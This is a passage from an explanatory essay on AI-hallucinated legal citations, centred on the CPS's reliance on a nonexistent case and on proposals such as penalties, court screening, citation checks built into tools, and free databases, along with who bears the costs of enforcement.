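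On 29 October the High Court called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but dismissed the challenge. As Rose explains in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026), the judges asked whether the principles themselves were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the rest. In their view, the decision to prosecute could therefore stand without *R v J*.

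The judgment does not mention AI. The *Guardian* reported that the reference apparently came from an AI summary on a web search page, while the CPS said only that the error came from legal research on the internet. EconoTimes' *UK High Court Dismisses Challenge After CPS Record Cites Nonexistent Case* (2026) reports that the CPS's published policy already required a trained person to check AI output and made an individual responsible for each use. Earlier in the year, the CPS had admitted citing hallucinated cases in an extradition appeal.

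### Who could have stopped it

Some judges think the signer's existing duty to check is enough. The signer chooses the tool, benefits from the time it saves and can look up the case. "Just do your job and read the cases," Scott Schlegel, a judge on the American Bar Association's AI task force, told AFP. On this view, stiffer penalties will persuade the people who still don't check.

The CPS case exposes a gap in this approach, because rules like Florida's cover only documents filed with a court, and the prosecutor's written reasons were an internal record. The High Court had already warned lawyers in June 2025 that misusing AI could lead to anything from a public rebuke to contempt proceedings or a referral to the police. Yet its judgment in the boy's case did not indicate any action against the prosecutor.

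Critics of relying on penalties also point out that reported cases kept rising after fines went up. Charlotin's database more than tripled between the end of 2025 and late November 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 25 cases in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a barrister in a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies relied on an invented ruling.

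These counts can't show that deterrence has failed, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs one year and 10% contain fabricated material. If they file 10,000 the next year and 3% do, the number of bad briefs triples from 100 to 300, even though lawyers have become much more careful.

AI use has very probably grown that fast in some courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in over a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara County, California, up from almost none in 2022. But the estimate depends heavily on method, as one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same 2026 complaints depending on its settings. The researchers calibrated their own estimate by comparing complaints with filings known to contain hallucinations and with filings from before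 ChatGPT. Their estimate is better than a raw detector score, but it covers only one type of document and doesn't show how many complaints contained hallucinations.

Penalties may work less well on people who have little time to check their work, because a larger fine doesn't give them more time. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), solo practices and firms of up to 25 lawyers made up 90% of the 129 firms and offices involved in 114 American cases. Most American law firms are small, so this doesn't prove that their lawyers are more careless, but it does suggest that many of the people caught have little spare time and no colleague to check their work.

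Liu and colleagues propose that courts automatically screen documents when they are filed or beforehand. Clerks already process many filings from people without lawyers. Los Angeles County has also worked with Stanford on AI tools for finding defects in default judgments, which courts enter when a defendant doesn't respond. Screening reaches everyone who files, including people who have never heard of AI hallucinations. It would suit default judgments particularly well because no opponent is there to object.

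In the CPS case, court screening would have come at least five months too late, because the prosecutor made her decision in April and her reasons became evidence only in October. The CPS could have caught *R v J* by running the same software on its own records when she saved them. The software would still have passed *R v JTB*, because that case exists, so the argument over what the case decided would have remained.

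The earliest check would have been in the drafting tool. Liu and colleagues want model providers to verify citations even in free products, and to have a model decline legal questions that are too hard for it or pass them to a stronger one. Built-in citation checks work in academic search tools. Tay tested 100 references and reviewed earlier studies, and found that tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit, which verify each citation with ordinary code, almost never invent a reference. Their remaining errors are mostly small mistakes in a citation's details and citations of real papers that don't support the claim.

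If the *Guardian*'s account is right, a search engine that looked up every case in its summaries would have caught *R v J* before the prosecutor saw it. English judgments have standard numbers that a program can easily recognise. Such a check seems the best of the proposals for dealing with invented sources, because one company's fix would protect all its users, including those who never check. But courts and journals can't compel a provider to do it, and they would still need to check for themselves because some people will use other tools. Buying a specialised legal product doesn't fully solve the problem either. Only 34 of Pfefferkorn's 114 cases named the AI tool, but six of those involved a Westlaw product and three a Lexis one.

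The prosecutor could already have checked for free, so the free access to official opinions that Liu and colleagues also want would not have helped. The real *R v JTB* is on BAILII, a free database of British judgments, where a search for *R v J* would presumably have found nothing. Free sources do help people who want to check but can't afford to, and they make screening software more accurate.

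### Who bears the cost of enforcement

Every way of catching fabrications will lead to some false accusations. Under EMNLP's rule, wrongly deciding that one obscure report was made up could bar a whole team for two years, including co-authors who never saw the reference list. Having a person confirm each finding reduces this risk, as does requiring incontrovertible evidence, as arXiv does. Letting the accused produce the source also helps, provided someone can trace the copy to a court or publisher, since the lawyers in *Mata* supplied invented copies when Castel asked for them.

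A public list of cases can suggest guilt that nobody has proved. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) includes confirmed, suspected and disputed cases, and he warns that being listed doesn't establish that a person used AI or behaved dishonestly.

Penalties can also fall on people who did not choose the citation. Florida's courts may dismiss a case over a false authority, which punishes the lawyer's client. The consequences are usually milder, and Charlotin told AFP that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits."

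People without lawyers bear the greatest burden. They account for about 60% of the American cases in Charlotin's database, according to UNC Law Library, and for 64% of Lee's entries if the group includes lawyers and unrepresented companies acting for themselves. Many cannot afford a lawyer or a citator subscription and rely on free chatbots, so they are the most likely to receive an invented case and the least able to recognise it.

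Florida holds people who represent themselves to the same standard as lawyers. That protects their opponents, who waste just as much time on an invented case whoever cites it. But a penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know that chatbots invent cases. Liu and colleagues found no mention of AI in court instructions for unrepresented people, such as New Jersey's guide from December 2024. They recommend that courts explain the risk and the possible sanctions, and point people to a free way to check citations. This would cost little and make a later penalty fairer. A ban on filing without a lawyer, like the one in Florida, is much harsher for someone who can't afford a lawyer, since it may end their case.

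Canada has gone furthest in giving people the means to check citations. Because CanLII's database is free, Liu and colleagues think courts there can reasonably expect anyone to confirm that a case exists. At two minutes each, a person could look up the 15 citations in a brief like the husband's in *Shahid* in half an hour. But CanLII bans automated agents, so free checking software can't look up the citations for that person or screen a court's filings.

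Free access has not kept Canada's reported cases low. Charlotin's database held 173 Canadian cases and 1,116 American ones when AFP wrote about it in June 2026. That is about four per million people in Canada and three per million in the United States. The comparison is rough, because Charlotin may find a different share of each country's decisions. CanLII may even raise Canada's count, since a judge or opponent who can look up any case for free is more likely to discover that a cited case is missing.
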